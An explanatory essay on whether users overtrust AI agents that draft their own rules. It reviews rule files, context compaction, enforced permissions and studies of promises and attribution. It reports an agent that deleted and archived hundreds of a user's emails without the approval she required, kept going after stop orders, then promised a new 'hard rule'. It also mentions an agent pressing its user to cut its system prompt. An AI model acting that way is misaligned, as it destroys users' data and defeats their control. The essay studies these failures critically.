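# Do Users Overtrust AI Agents That Help Write Their Own Rules?

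## What does it mean for an AI agent to help write its own rules?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send email on a user's behalf. People usually give agents standing instructions in ordinary prose, such as "ask before deleting anything" or "run the tests before committing code". Users can write these instructions themselves or ask the agent to draft them. Some agents also write rules for themselves after a mistake. A self-written rule is a rule about an agent's behaviour that the agent drafted, alone or with a user. The question is whether seeing an AI write a rule leads people to expect it to follow the rule more reliably than it will.

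The question arises in a February 2026 case involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps. After using the agent for weeks to sort a small test inbox, Yue gave it access to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent instead trashed or archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. In one command from her screenshots, transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the agent had added the comment "Nuclear option" above an order to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue twice told it to stop, then ran to the computer to kill the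 processes by hand.

Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It said that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that it had now written a "hard rule" into its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. The message ended, "I'm sorry. It won't happen again." A week or so later, speakers at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona were still discussing the case. Fortune (2026) quoted Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, asking how people can delegate to such systems "in a trusted way".

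How much Yue could expect from the new rule depends on why her first instruction failed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's working history, which dropped her instruction. If she is right, the new rule was a real fix. She had given the original instruction only in the chat, while the new rule was in the agent's memory file, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the contents of that file effectively survive condensing. But the benefit came from where the rule was stored, so Yue would have gained just as much by typing the same line into the file herself.

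Other details fit her explanation less well. Her orders to stop were recent messages, yet the agent carried on (though a message sent in the middle of a run may not reach the model in time). Yue also said that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed one and had not worked this part out. If the model could see her order but gave more weight to other text, copying the order into a file would help much less. The OECD's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), says that the agent ignored her rule, while Yue says that the software lost it, and these two explanations lead to quite different expectations of how well the replacement rule will work.

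Yue's question restated the instruction, so the model could have written the "Yes, I remember" in the agent's reply from the question alone. It could also have written "It won't happen again" whether or not anything had changed to make that true.

### Dictation, approval and unprompted rules

Agents come to write rules in at least three ways, and these leave the user with different grounds for confidence.

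In dictation, the user decides what the rule is and the agent writes it up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its standing instructions from a text file, CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives the example of a user typing "add this to CLAUDE.md". The agent chooses the wording and the placement. Its paraphrase can narrow or weaken the rule, but the user knows what the rule ought to say and can check the written version.

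An agent does more of the work when it drafts rules for the user to approve. In Claude Code, for example, the /init command has the agent analyse a codebase and generate a starting file of build commands, test instructions and conventions. An optional setting makes it ask follow-up questions and present a proposal for the user to review before it writes any files. Users probably find it easier to delete a bad line from such a draft than to notice that a needed one is missing.

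Agents also write some rules unprompted. Claude Code's "auto memory" feature, which is on by default, has the agent save notes on the user's corrections and on approaches the user has confirmed. The agent decides which notes will be useful later. The user sees a short notice such as "Saved 2 memories" and can open, edit or delete the files, but does not have to approve them. Similarly, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default operating manual for a new agent, instructs agents to record a user's stable preferences in files as commands beginning with "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", and lets them update these files without asking.

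Yue's "hard rule" counts as unprompted because she did not ask for it. But the template, as currently worded, tells agents to document their mistakes so they don't repeat them, so an agent that writes a new rule after an error may be following that instruction. Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, says on its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* that the agents write hard rules down "because understanding a principle doesn't guarantee following it".

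In practice the three cases overlap. Anthropic lists the user as the writer of CLAUDE.md and Claude as the writer of auto memory, but explains on the same page how to have Claude write CLAUDE.md. A line in an old file may have begun as a user's complaint, which one session of an agent summarized and a later session kept when tidying the file.

Developers also consult models about the documents that govern them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith report that several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text, although Amanda Askell wrote most of the document. They want the model's agreement because they think imposed values are likely to be brittle, whereas values that their holder has examined and endorsed are more robust. This is a hope, not a measured result.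 It also concerns a document used in training, which changes the model itself, while a rule file changes only what the model reads. Askell and Carlsmith concede that even after training, Claude's behaviour may not always match the text. So their argument lends little support to a rule that an agent has just written into a text file.

### How a written rule acts on a model

A rule file is a text file of standing instructions or memories that software loads into an agent's input. Several steps lie between the file and the agent's behaviour, and a rule can fail at any of them.

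When a session begins, the program that surrounds the model has to copy the file into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md as a message after the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index, whichever comes first, and generally does not pass the main conversation's memory to subagents, the helper agents that take on parts of a task. OpenClaw's template reserves MEMORY.md, where Yue's agent wrote its hard rule, for direct chats with the user and keeps it out of group chats. The Bau Lab describes an arrangement in which the software inserts AGENTS.md automatically, while the agent opens MEMORY.md by following an instruction in AGENTS.md. A hard rule in MEMORY.md therefore takes effect only if the agent first obeys that instruction.

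Once the rule file is in the context window, the model generates its next step from that file together with the system prompt, the task, the emails or code it has read and its own earlier output. Anthropic describes its rule files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't promise strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or in conflict. If two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence.

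Conflicts between rules can be hard to spot in advance. OpenClaw's template requires confirmation for destructive actions that the user did not ask for, and a later heading encourages the agent to be proactive. These lines don't obviously contradict each other, but an agent told to clean up an inbox has to judge whether the request covers deletion, and the surrounding text may influence that judgement either way.

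The rule also has to stay in the context window. When a long task fills the window, the software makes room by replacing the older part of the working history with a summary, a process called context compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how this worked in late 2026, some months after Yue's accident. A model summarises the older turns of the conversation, the software keeps recent messages intact, and the complete transcript stays on disk, outside the context window. When the history is too long even for the summarising model, the software gives the user's older messages a quarter of that model's input budget. It trims each message to at most 2,000 characters and, if they still do not all fit, selects some from across the history.

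OpenClaw's developers have built in protections. For example, the software keeps a copy of the user's active request and reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files before compaction starts. But the developers acknowledge that older details and pending requests may still leave the model's context, and they call the fallback for a failed summary "deliberately lossy". If the summary times out, the software can drop older messages without summarising them, and it posts no notice in the chat. If those messages included an instruction, the user has no obvious sign that the agent is now working without it.

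An instruction saved in a file is much safer than one that exists only in the chat, which is exposed to all of this. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and inserts it again, but rules in subfolders come back only when the agent next reads a file they apply to.

An enforced permission avoids these steps because software outside the model applies it, whatever the model decides. In Claude Code, an administrator can list tools, commands or file paths that the program will block. A user can also attach a hook, which is a shell command that the program runs at a fixed moment, such as just before the agent uses a tool. The hook can stop the action. The model may still generate a command to delete the inbox, but the program does not execute it. Compaction cannot erase such a limit, because the limit does not depend on the model's context. If Yue had given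 her agent an email login with no power to delete or archive, losing her instruction would have led only to some unwanted suggestions. Her attempts to halt the agent show the same difference. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a plain "stop" message hard-coded into it, but her differently worded orders apparently reached the model as ordinary text.

Enforced permissions cover only what someone thought to specify, so a block on deleting does not prevent archiving. An agent can also help write them. Claude Code's interactive set-up, for example, can propose hooks as well as prose instructions. Who wrote a control is therefore a separate question from what enforces it. The phrase "hard rule" blurs the two because it suggests enforcement, but the reported remedy in Yue's case was a line of text.

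### Trust, compliance and overtrust

Trust, in the everyday sense, is a readiness to rely on someone or something when failure would have serious consequences. It mixes feeling, habit and judgement, so it is hard to compare with an agent's record. Two narrower quantities are easier to compare. Expected compliance, *E*, is the probability a user assigns to the agent keeping a rule. Observed compliance, *C*, is the share of relevant occasions on which the agent keeps it. A user overtrusts the agent when *E* is higher than *C*.

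Whether a user's trust is too high depends on which occasions are relevant. Yue blamed her mistake on overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox. Her expectation may have been accurate for that inbox and far too high for one large enough to trigger compaction. The rule she overtrusted was the one she had typed herself. The agent's rule came afterwards, and the press accounts don't cover what happened after its promise, so the incident is an example of overtrust but not of overtrust caused by AI authorship.

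To isolate the part that authorship plays, one needs the authorship effect: the change in expected compliance that comes from who wrote the rule, with the wording kept the same. A positive effect is not yet a mistake. If agents really do keep their own rules more often, users ought to expect more of those rules. Authorship therefore causes overtrust only if

(*E* for AI-written − *E* for user-written) > (*C* for AI-written − *C* for user-written).

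The left side is the extra compliance that users expect when an AI wrote the rule, and the right side is the extra compliance they actually get. Because overtrust is defined as *E* − *C*, the condition holds exactly when overtrust is larger for the AI-written rule than for the user-written one. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | AI-written rule | User-written rule | Difference |
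|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compliance (*E*) | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Observed compliance (*C*) | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Overtrust (*E* − *C*) | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |

Users here expect compliance to be 15 points higher for the AI-written rule than for the other rule, but it is only 5 points higher, so the condition holds. They overtrust the AI-written rule by 20 points, 10 of which are due to authorship and 10 of which would be there whoever wrote it. If agents instead kept the AI-written rule 80% of the time, the difference in observed compliance would rise to 15 points and the users' additional confidence would be justified, even though they would still overtrust both rules by 10 points.

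The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Sceptical users might expect agents to follow a user-written rule 50% of the time and an AI-written rule 60% of the time, when agents actually follow both 80% of the time. The left side (10 points) then exceeds the right (zero), but these users don't overtrust the agent, because authorship has only moved a low estimate closer to the truth. Overtrust also requires expected compliance with the AI-written rule to be higher than observed compliance with it.

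Keeping the wording the same matters because an agent's draft may be better written than the user's. Anthropic advises users to write "Run `npm test` before committing" rather than "Test your changes", because Claude follows specific instructions more consistently. So a user may be right to expect more from a precise AI draft than from their own vague line, because of its wording rather than its authorship. If the wording and file are the same, the model receives the same input in a fresh session whoever wrote the rule, unless something in the context records the author. Without such a record, there is no evident reason for observed compliance to differ, and any effect of authorship on users' expectations would widen the gap between those expectations and the agent's behaviour. Matters are less clear within the session in which the agent drafted the rule, because the drafting is then also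 part of the model's input.

Yue's exchange would be a poor test of any of this because she received the rule together with a confession, an apology and a promise, each of which could raise a user's confidence by itself. No known experiment has separated them and measured all four quantities.

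## When people write their own rules, do they keep them better?

When a colleague says "I've made myself a rule about that", most people take it as some evidence that the colleague will keep the rule. A user who watches an AI agent write a rule may draw the same inference. Experiments on goals, group policies and promises suggest that this inference is moderately reliable for people. People act more on commitments they make themselves, partly because they tend to commit to things they were already willing to do. Observers also tend to expect more follow-through than they see. None of these experiments asked people to write a prohibition for themselves and then counted how often they broke it.

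### Goals people write and goals they receive

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to AI-drafted rules in *Optimized but Unowned*. They fixed their main predictions in advance and recruited 470 American adults. Every participant wrote at least 100 words about the past year. One randomly chosen group then read a short explanation of what makes a goal specific and measurable, and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had drafted from what they had written, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

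The AI's goals were better by the usual standards. A second language model scored all 1,410 goals out of 5 for being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and gave the AI's goals an average of 4.69, compared with 3.70 for the others. Human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90. But people given the AI's goals felt much less attached to them than people who wrote their own. Psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, averaged 6.22 out of 7 for self-written goals and 4.19 for the AI's. Commitment averaged 6.05 and 4.53. The gaps were 1.38 and 1.19 standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The loss of ownership was about 55% greater among people with little general confidence in their own abilities than among people with a lot.

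Two weeks later, 332 of the participants came back. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of their three goals, compared with 46.6% of those who had received goals from the AI. Participants who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

This is a big difference, but it is not clear that writing the goals caused it. People in the first group chose the topics of their goals as well as the wording, so they could pick something they already meant to do. Someone who was going to take up running anyway would report progress on a running goal no matter who had drafted it. Chi and colleagues calculate that feeling ownership of the goals accounted for 32% of the effect on action, and they regard the causal direction as unambiguous because they measured ownership two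 weeks before they asked about action. The timing rules out that acting on a goal created the feeling of owning it, but there could still be a common cause, since a goal that fits a person's existing plans would probably both feel like their own and get done.

Goals also differ from the rules people give to AI agents. A goal counted as acted on if the participant reported one concrete step. A prohibition such as "Never delete an email without asking" has to hold every time, even when the person who wrote it is busy with something else, so extra motivation to get started may not help much.

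### Willing people choose rules

Evidence on shared rules supports the same conclusion and has a similar weakness. Pranab Bardhan found in 2000 that farmers are less likely to violate irrigation rules when they made the rules themselves. But the villages that agree on such rules may be the ones where farmers were already cooperating. Economists call this problem selection. People who choose a rule differ from people who don't, so comparing chosen rules with imposed ones doesn't separate the effect of choosing from those differences.

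In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the two by letting everybody vote on a rule and then sometimes ignoring the votes. Their 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, meeting one other member of the group in each round. Two players who both cooperated got 50 points each, and two who both defected got 40. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the other with 10, so a player always earned more by defecting. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine players who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48. A computer then decided at random whether to count the group's votes and, if it did not, imposed or withheld the fine at random. The players learned whether the fine would apply and whether their votes or the computer had decided it.

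In the first round with the fine, 72% of players cooperated when a vote had introduced it and 50% when the computer had imposed it. But supporters of the fine made up 76% of the players in the first group and 52% in the second. The researchers knew how everyone had voted, so they could compare players who had voted the same way.

| Cooperation in the first round with the fine | Vote brought it in | Computer imposed it |
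|---|---|---|
| Players who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Players who voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

Respecting the group's choice raised cooperation by 24 points among players who wanted the fine, but at first made no difference among players who did not. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 66% of the total rise in cooperation under a voted fine to the fine itself, 26% to the group choosing it and only 8% to selection.

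Supporters might have learned from a successful vote that they had like-minded partners. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran further sessions in which they told some players that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine, and then had the computer impose it. Supporters in these sessions cooperated 62.5% of the time, still well short of 82%.

This is good evidence that choosing a rule can change behaviour, though the players only picked between two options rather than drafting a rule themselves. The software also applied the fine automatically, so nobody could break the rule. The researchers instead measured cooperation under it, and even with the fine, cooperating paid off only if the partner was at least 94% likely to do the same. The vote may have worked by making supporters more confident in one another.

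*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) looked at a task where other people's behaviour did not matter. In the experiment, 216 students at the University of York added up sets of numbers for 20 minutes and earned either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. In some groups of three the members voted on the pay scheme, and in others a computer chose it. When paid per correct answer, students in the voting groups got 47.8 sums right on average, against 41.0 where the computer had chosen. The difference of 6.8 is statistically significant and looks like a benefit of choosing.

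But students who had voted for pay per answer scored much higher under it (51.25) than students who had voted against it and lost (36.2). They made up 77% of the groups that adopted the scheme and only 55.6% of all voters. Weighting the two kinds of student by their share of all voters gives a fairer average for the voting groups:

0.556 × 51.25 + 0.444 × 36.2 ≈ 44.6

The gap shrinks from 6.8 to about 3.5 sums, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Roughly half of the apparent benefit therefore came from selection. The other half may be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest real effect. The researchers suggest that choosing a rule may matter mainly when people's results depend on one another. If so, someone who writes and keeps a rule alone would probably get little help from having chosen it.

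### What a promise is worth

A self-written rule can also serve as a promise, especially when its author shows it to someone they have let down. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game where one player decides whether to trust another, who can then act generously or keep the money. Players who could send a message beforehand often promised to be generous, and the messages made generous behaviour more common. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, meaning that a promise raises the other person's expectations and the promiser would feel guilty about disappointing them.

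People might instead keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged short messages before either knew which of them would have to make a decision. A computer then picked one of them to choose between taking 14 euros and leaving the partner with nothing, or taking 10 euros and giving the partner a five-in-six chance of 12. Half of the deciders got a new partner before choosing. The new partner did not know about the switch and had usually received a promise from someone else, which the decider could read. These deciders therefore faced a person with similar expectations, but had not promised that person anything themselves.

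In Vanberg's experiment, deciders who had promised to be generous were generous 73% of the time when they kept their original partner, and 54% of the time when they faced a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Deciders who kept their partner but had promised nothing were generous 52% of the time. People were apparently honouring their own word, and the partner's expectations alone had no visible effect. However, the pairs wrote back and forth, and many of their promises were probably made in exchange for a promise from the partner. The motives behind a one-sided promise may well be different.

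Selection is a problem here too, because trustworthy people may be more inclined to promise. Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, found that players who wrote a promise were more trustworthy even when the experimenters never delivered it. But average trustworthiness did not fall in a version of the game that allowed messages but not promises. If selection explains these results, a promise would be useful evidence about its author even if making it did not change the author's behavior, provided that some people refuse to promise what they don't intend to do. A system that writes whatever rule its user asks for provides no such evidence.

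People may also keep promises better when they word them themselves. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. Free-form messages worked far better, but they can also contain reasons, jokes and appeals, so the experiment does not show that composing the promise made the difference.

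Even when promises work, people break a fair number of them. The deciders in Jena broke 27% of the promises they had made to their own partners, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, put the usual figure in such games at about a quarter. Observers don't seem to allow for this. Chen and Houser (2016), in *Promises and lies*, showed students 80 handwritten messages from an earlier trust game and offered them money for correctly guessing what the writers did next. The students did slightly better than chance because they could tell promises from empty talk and rightly trusted promises more, but they could not tell which promises the writers had kept. They trusted longer promises more, although writers broke long and short ones equally often, and they failed to notice that writers more often broke promises that mentioned money. Zhang and colleagues summarise the experiment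 as showing that observers overestimated promise-keeping. In the terms used for AI agents, the observers' expected compliance was higher than the observed compliance.

Promises to do something new deserve particular caution. The same researchers analysed a repeated game in which 42 people could tell an AI opponent what they were about to do before each move. When players announced a move they had not yet made in that game, they followed through only 40% of the time. A rule written after a failure is similar, because it announces behaviour that its author has no record of. The comparison is rough, since these players could profit from misleading their opponent. Still, eight language models prompted to forecast the players' moves gave the announcements too much weight, putting the chance of follow-through at 69% on average.

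### Five routes from authorship to compliance

These findings suggest five ways that writing a rule could make its author more likely to keep it. Each has requirements that people usually meet without thinking about them, but an AI agent may or may not meet them.

The simplest way writing a rule could improve compliance is by helping people remember it. Chi and colleagues' participants recalled goals they had written better than goals they had retyped. But to improve compliance, the memory has to last until the rule applies and then come to mind without a reminder. The participants had an easier task, because they only had to recall their goals when a survey asked them to.

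An author may also understand the rule better. A farmer who helped to draw up an irrigation rota would know what problem it was meant to solve and could judge whether it should apply in an unusually wet year. This requires the author to have worked out the reasons while writing and to remember them later. There is little evidence for this benefit. People in the goals experiment rated the AI's goals as no less clear than their own, but a person can know what a goal requires without knowing why it is there. Understanding is also the easiest benefit to pass on to others, because an author can write the reasons down.

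Wanting to be consistent leads people to keep a rule they wrote only if they see the rule as their own, notice that an action would break it, and mind being inconsistent. Someone who just copies out a rule may not see it as their own. Vanberg's result is the best evidence that this motive exists, at least for promises that people make to each other.

Fear of guilt and fear of a lost reputation depend on other people in different ways. As Charness and Dufwenberg describe guilt, people feel it only if there is someone to disappoint, they have a belief about what that person expects, and they are capable of feeling bad about letting that person down. A breach harms someone's reputation only if others detect it, remember who was responsible and treat that person differently afterwards. Fear for one's reputation therefore doesn't deter a breach that nobody is likely to discover, though guilt still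 can. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the 2006 experiment under a double-blind procedure, intended to remove any worry about what an onlooker might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Finally, the agent that acts on the rule has to be the one that wrote it. Most of the other routes depend on this, because the memories and motives have to belong to whoever eventually acts. This is normally true of an individual person, but not of organisations where staff inherit rules from their predecessors, and it is uncertain for an AI agent that reads in one session a rule it wrote in another. The partner switch in Jena gives some evidence of what happens when the condition fails. Participants who could open the relevant earlier conversation did so 96% of the time, so nearly all the switched deciders knew whether their new partner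 had received a promise. Reading another person's promise shortly before acting made almost no difference to what they did. Among those who had themselves made a promise to someone else, 54% were generous to a new partner who had received a promise and 52% to one who had not.

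## What do people infer when an AI writes a rule for itself?

Users see only the finished rule, so they have to guess what effect, if any, writing it had on the agent. Research on related judgements gives some idea of how people make that guess. Psychologists have studied what people think a robot believes, how much credit they give it for ideas and whether they would trust an AI to police a company. Economists have tested whether people believe a promise that ChatGPT may have drafted. The results are mixed, and none of these experiments measured how often people expect an agent to keep a rule about its own behaviour.

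### Reading attitudes into assigned words

Two mental habits could lead a user to infer a lot from a rule an AI wrote for itself. One is agency attribution, which means treating a system as the source of its own actions, with intentions or attitudes behind them. The other is correspondence bias, the tendency to infer an attitude from behaviour even when the situation explains the behaviour.

The classic demonstration of correspondence bias is a 1967 study by Edward Jones and Victor Harris. Participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated what the writers really thought. Some participants believed the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others believed someone else had assigned it. An assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's opinions, because the writer would have had to argue the other side if told to. Participants made some allowance for this, but not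 enough. They still judged writers assigned the pro-Castro side to be more favourable to Castro than writers assigned the anti-Castro side.

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a rule against deleting emails, and it does. The agent would probably have written a rule encouraging it to delete emails freely if the user had wanted that instead. The rule is therefore weak evidence of anything about the agent except its willingness to write what users ask for. But correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character even when the situation explains it, suggests that users will draw a stronger conclusion anyway.

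Edwards and Edwards (2022) tested whether people make the same inference about robots. Each of 231 American adults watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and viewers learned whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it. The speeches for and against differed only in the words that reversed their meaning. The researchers excluded anyone who opposed legalisation, so everyone in the analysis disagreed with the speeches against it.

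Viewers inferred that both the human and the robot held attitudes matching their speeches, even when they knew that the speaker had no choice. The inference was stronger for the robot, but only when it took the unpopular side. After a speech against legalisation, viewers rated the robot's support for it at 2.56 on a 7-point scale and the human's at 3.89, which is close to neutral. After a speech in favour, they rated the two about the same. Viewers were also more confident that they knew the robot's true beliefs (4.95 out of 7) than the human's (4.42). Learning that the speaker had no choice did not make them noticeably less confident.

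The viewers may have noticed that the speech was assigned. They formed a better impression of the robot when it had been told to give the unpopular speech (4.71 out of 7) than when it had chosen to (3.90), but the assignment did not improve their impression of the human. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may not think a robot can have a private opinion separate from its programmed behaviour. A person can argue a case while disagreeing with it, but a robot that argues against legalisation may seem to oppose it, regardless of who chose its position.

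Users could trust an agent's rules too much without believing it has a mind, if they take a rule as a report of the agent's settings. When an agent writes "never delete without asking", they may assume that it now asks before deleting. This is a poor account of how language models work, because the agent generates the rule on one occasion and its actions on others.

The experiment's most important limitation as evidence about rules, however, is that viewers penalized the robot more than the human only for the unpopular speech. When the speakers took the popular side, viewers inferred no more from the robot's words than from the human's. A rule that protects a user's inbox is closer to the popular speech, because the user wants to hear it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people will read an attitude into an agent's rule, but gives little reason to think they will read more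 into it than into a colleague's.

Attributing an attitude to an agent is also different from expecting it to comply with a rule. Viewers never predicted what the robot would do next. Someone could think an agent favours asking first and still doubt that it will remember to ask on the thousandth email. It is also hard to say the viewers were wrong about Pepper's attitude, because it may not have one, whereas anyone can count how often an agent keeps a rule.

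Pepper also differs from a text agent in having a face, a voice and gestures, which may encourage people to treat it as a person. But a text agent answers questions, explains itself and apologises, while Pepper only recited a script, so it isn't obvious which one people would see as having firmer attitudes. Users of an agent may also have weeks of experience with it, rather than one minute of video.

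### Credit for behaviour that seems self-generated

Correspondence bias concerns how much weight people give the situation when they explain behaviour. A related question is whether it matters to people that a machine's behaviour comes from the machine itself. Gary (2014) studied this with a humanoid robot called Robovie in a University of Washington dissertation, *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*.

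In the first of four studies, 24 adults each spent about half an hour designing a miniature Zen rock garden with Robovie, a robot operated by two hidden experimenters. The robot showed pictures, asked questions and gave encouragement, but never made a concrete suggestion. Even so, when participants divided ten points of credit between themselves and the robot, they gave it a median of five. If the design won an award, 83% wanted Robovie's name on it.

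The second study tested whether this credit depended on where people thought the behaviour came from. Eighty adults recruited online watched the same four-minute video of Robovie working with a man called Matt. Half had read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own while a hidden experimenter monitored the recording. The other half had read that a hidden experimenter controlled all three. All the participants then rated the robot on scales from 0 to 6.

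| Average rating of the robot (0 to 6) | Described as acting on its own | Described as remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agency | 2.95 | 1.38 |
| Making plans and working toward a goal | 3.88 | 1.50 |
| Exercising self-restraint | 2.83 | 1.18 |
| Telling right from wrong and trying to do right | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Credit for design ideas | 3.05 | 1.33 |

This design has the same logic as a test of the authorship effect. The robot's behaviour stayed the same, but changing the account of its source more than doubled the ratings for agency and for credit. A third study, with 240 adults, varied the source of the robot's speech, movement and gaze separately, and found that the source of its speech mattered for perceived agency, rather than the source of its movement or gaze. That makes the result more relevant to agents that communicate mainly in words.

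The self-restraint rating comes closest to measuring the ability to keep a rule. It was much higher when people believed that the robot was acting on its own, but it still reached only 2.83, just under the middle of the scale, compared with 5.03 for Matt. Participants thought that a self-directed robot had more self-control than a puppet, without thinking that it had very much.

The contrast with a puppet probably also exaggerates the effect of authorship. A remotely controlled robot makes no decisions, but an agent working under a user's rule still decides how to apply it, so a user who wrote the rule has no reason to see the agent as a puppet. The difference between an agent that follows the user's rule and one that follows its own is much smaller than the difference Gary described to participants. Credit for past ideas is also different from confidence in future conduct. Gary found that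 perceived agency statistically accounted for the extra credit, but participants rated agency and credit in the same sitting, so the data can't show which led to the other.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI had decided for itself. Participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had each caused the losses. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, people rated the AI as the greater cause (80.4, against 42.2 for the user). In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had also specified the hacking rated the user as the greater cause (82, against 62.2 for the AI). Other participants read about an AI that had chosen the goal as well as the means, but this made no significant difference compared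 with choosing only the means.

These judgements are about blame for a crime, so they don't show what people expect of a rule, but they do suggest which rules users might see as their own and which as the agent's. Someone who dictates a rule would probably see it as their own, even if the agent typed it. Someone who says only "write yourself a rule so this doesn't happen again" has set the goal but left the means to the agent. They may see the rule as the agent's almost as much as if the agent had written it unprompted.

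People who build their own AI agents can feel that the agents make choices of their own, even when they understand the mechanisms they put in place. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) report this in *A Life of Its Own*, based on interviews with ten people who had built or modified AI companions with features such as long-term memory, timers that wake the model, and access to tools. One participant had set a timer to wake her agent, and on one occasion it used the time to look up a school that she had once mentioned regretting not attending. She acknowledged that she had set up the waking herself, but said that what the agent did next "was something he decided at that moment".

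Another participant's agent told her that the system prompt she had written for it was too controlling. At its "strong suggestion", she deleted much of the prompt. She treated the agent as somebody with a legitimate say in its own instructions, although she kept the right to step in when it made mistakes.

But feeling that an agent is autonomous did not always make these users trust it more. The participant who said that hers felt like "a being with a soul" restricted it to reading files after it had modified some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another let her agent order takeaway food but required it to ask before spending money. An agent with its own wishes may not want to follow a rule, so seeing an agent this way could make users expect more or less compliance, depending on what they think it wants.

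This is a small and unusual group. All ten were women whom Feng and colleagues recruited because they had sustained relationships with their agents, and nine described the agent as a romantic partner. Someone who uses an agent to sort email may feel none of this. But the interviews show that people can know how an agent works and still experience its choices as its own, so technical knowledge may not fully protect users.

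### An AI with nothing to gain

Another, simpler reason people may trust an AI with rules is that it seems to have no motive for breaking them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) examined this in five studies. In the first four, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of ensuring that it met ethical standards, for instance in how its suppliers treated workers. The AI and the executive had the same training and did the same tasks. The scenarios also stressed that the company had a financial incentive to cut corners.

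Participants preferred the AI in this role. In the first study, 259 people were somewhat more willing to buy the company's shoes when the AI was in charge (4.88 out of 7, against 4.53). In the third study, about a bank, 299 participants rated the arrangement 5.24 on average with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02, against 4.36), and this difference statistically accounted for part of the preference.

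The fourth study was meant to confirm that perceived motives explained the preference for the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues told some of the 601 participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If people preferred the AI because it seemed free of such motives, this information should have removed its advantage. Instead, the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead whether or not it had a bad record, though the gap was not quite statistically significant in either case. Participants still thought the human's motives were worse, even when both faced the same accusation, and the researchers take this as a sign of a deep-seated belief about human self-interest. That may be right, but the experiment could not establish that the belief caused the preference.

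In the same study, learning of the past misconduct reduced willingness to buy by 1.36 points when the AI was in charge and by 1.34 when the human was, so people did not excuse the AI. When an agent has just written a rule because it made a mistake, the mistake may affect the user's judgment at least as much as the rule does.

The fifth study matters most for self-written rules because it separated upholding rules from making them. Its 302 participants rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.89, close to an even split, when the job was to apply standards the company had already adopted, but 34.47 when the job was to decide what the standards should be. The preference for AI found in the earlier studies was therefore absent even for upholding rules, and participants favoured the human much more strongly for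 making them.

These results seem to suggest that people would have less confidence in an agent that writes its own rule, because it takes on the role they resist, setting standards, as well as the one they accept. But their objections may not apply to everyday rules. Participants who favoured a human for setting standards often said that moral decisions need human feeling and an understanding of context. A rule such as "Show the plan before deleting" hardly raises these issues, so users may be happy to let an agent write it.

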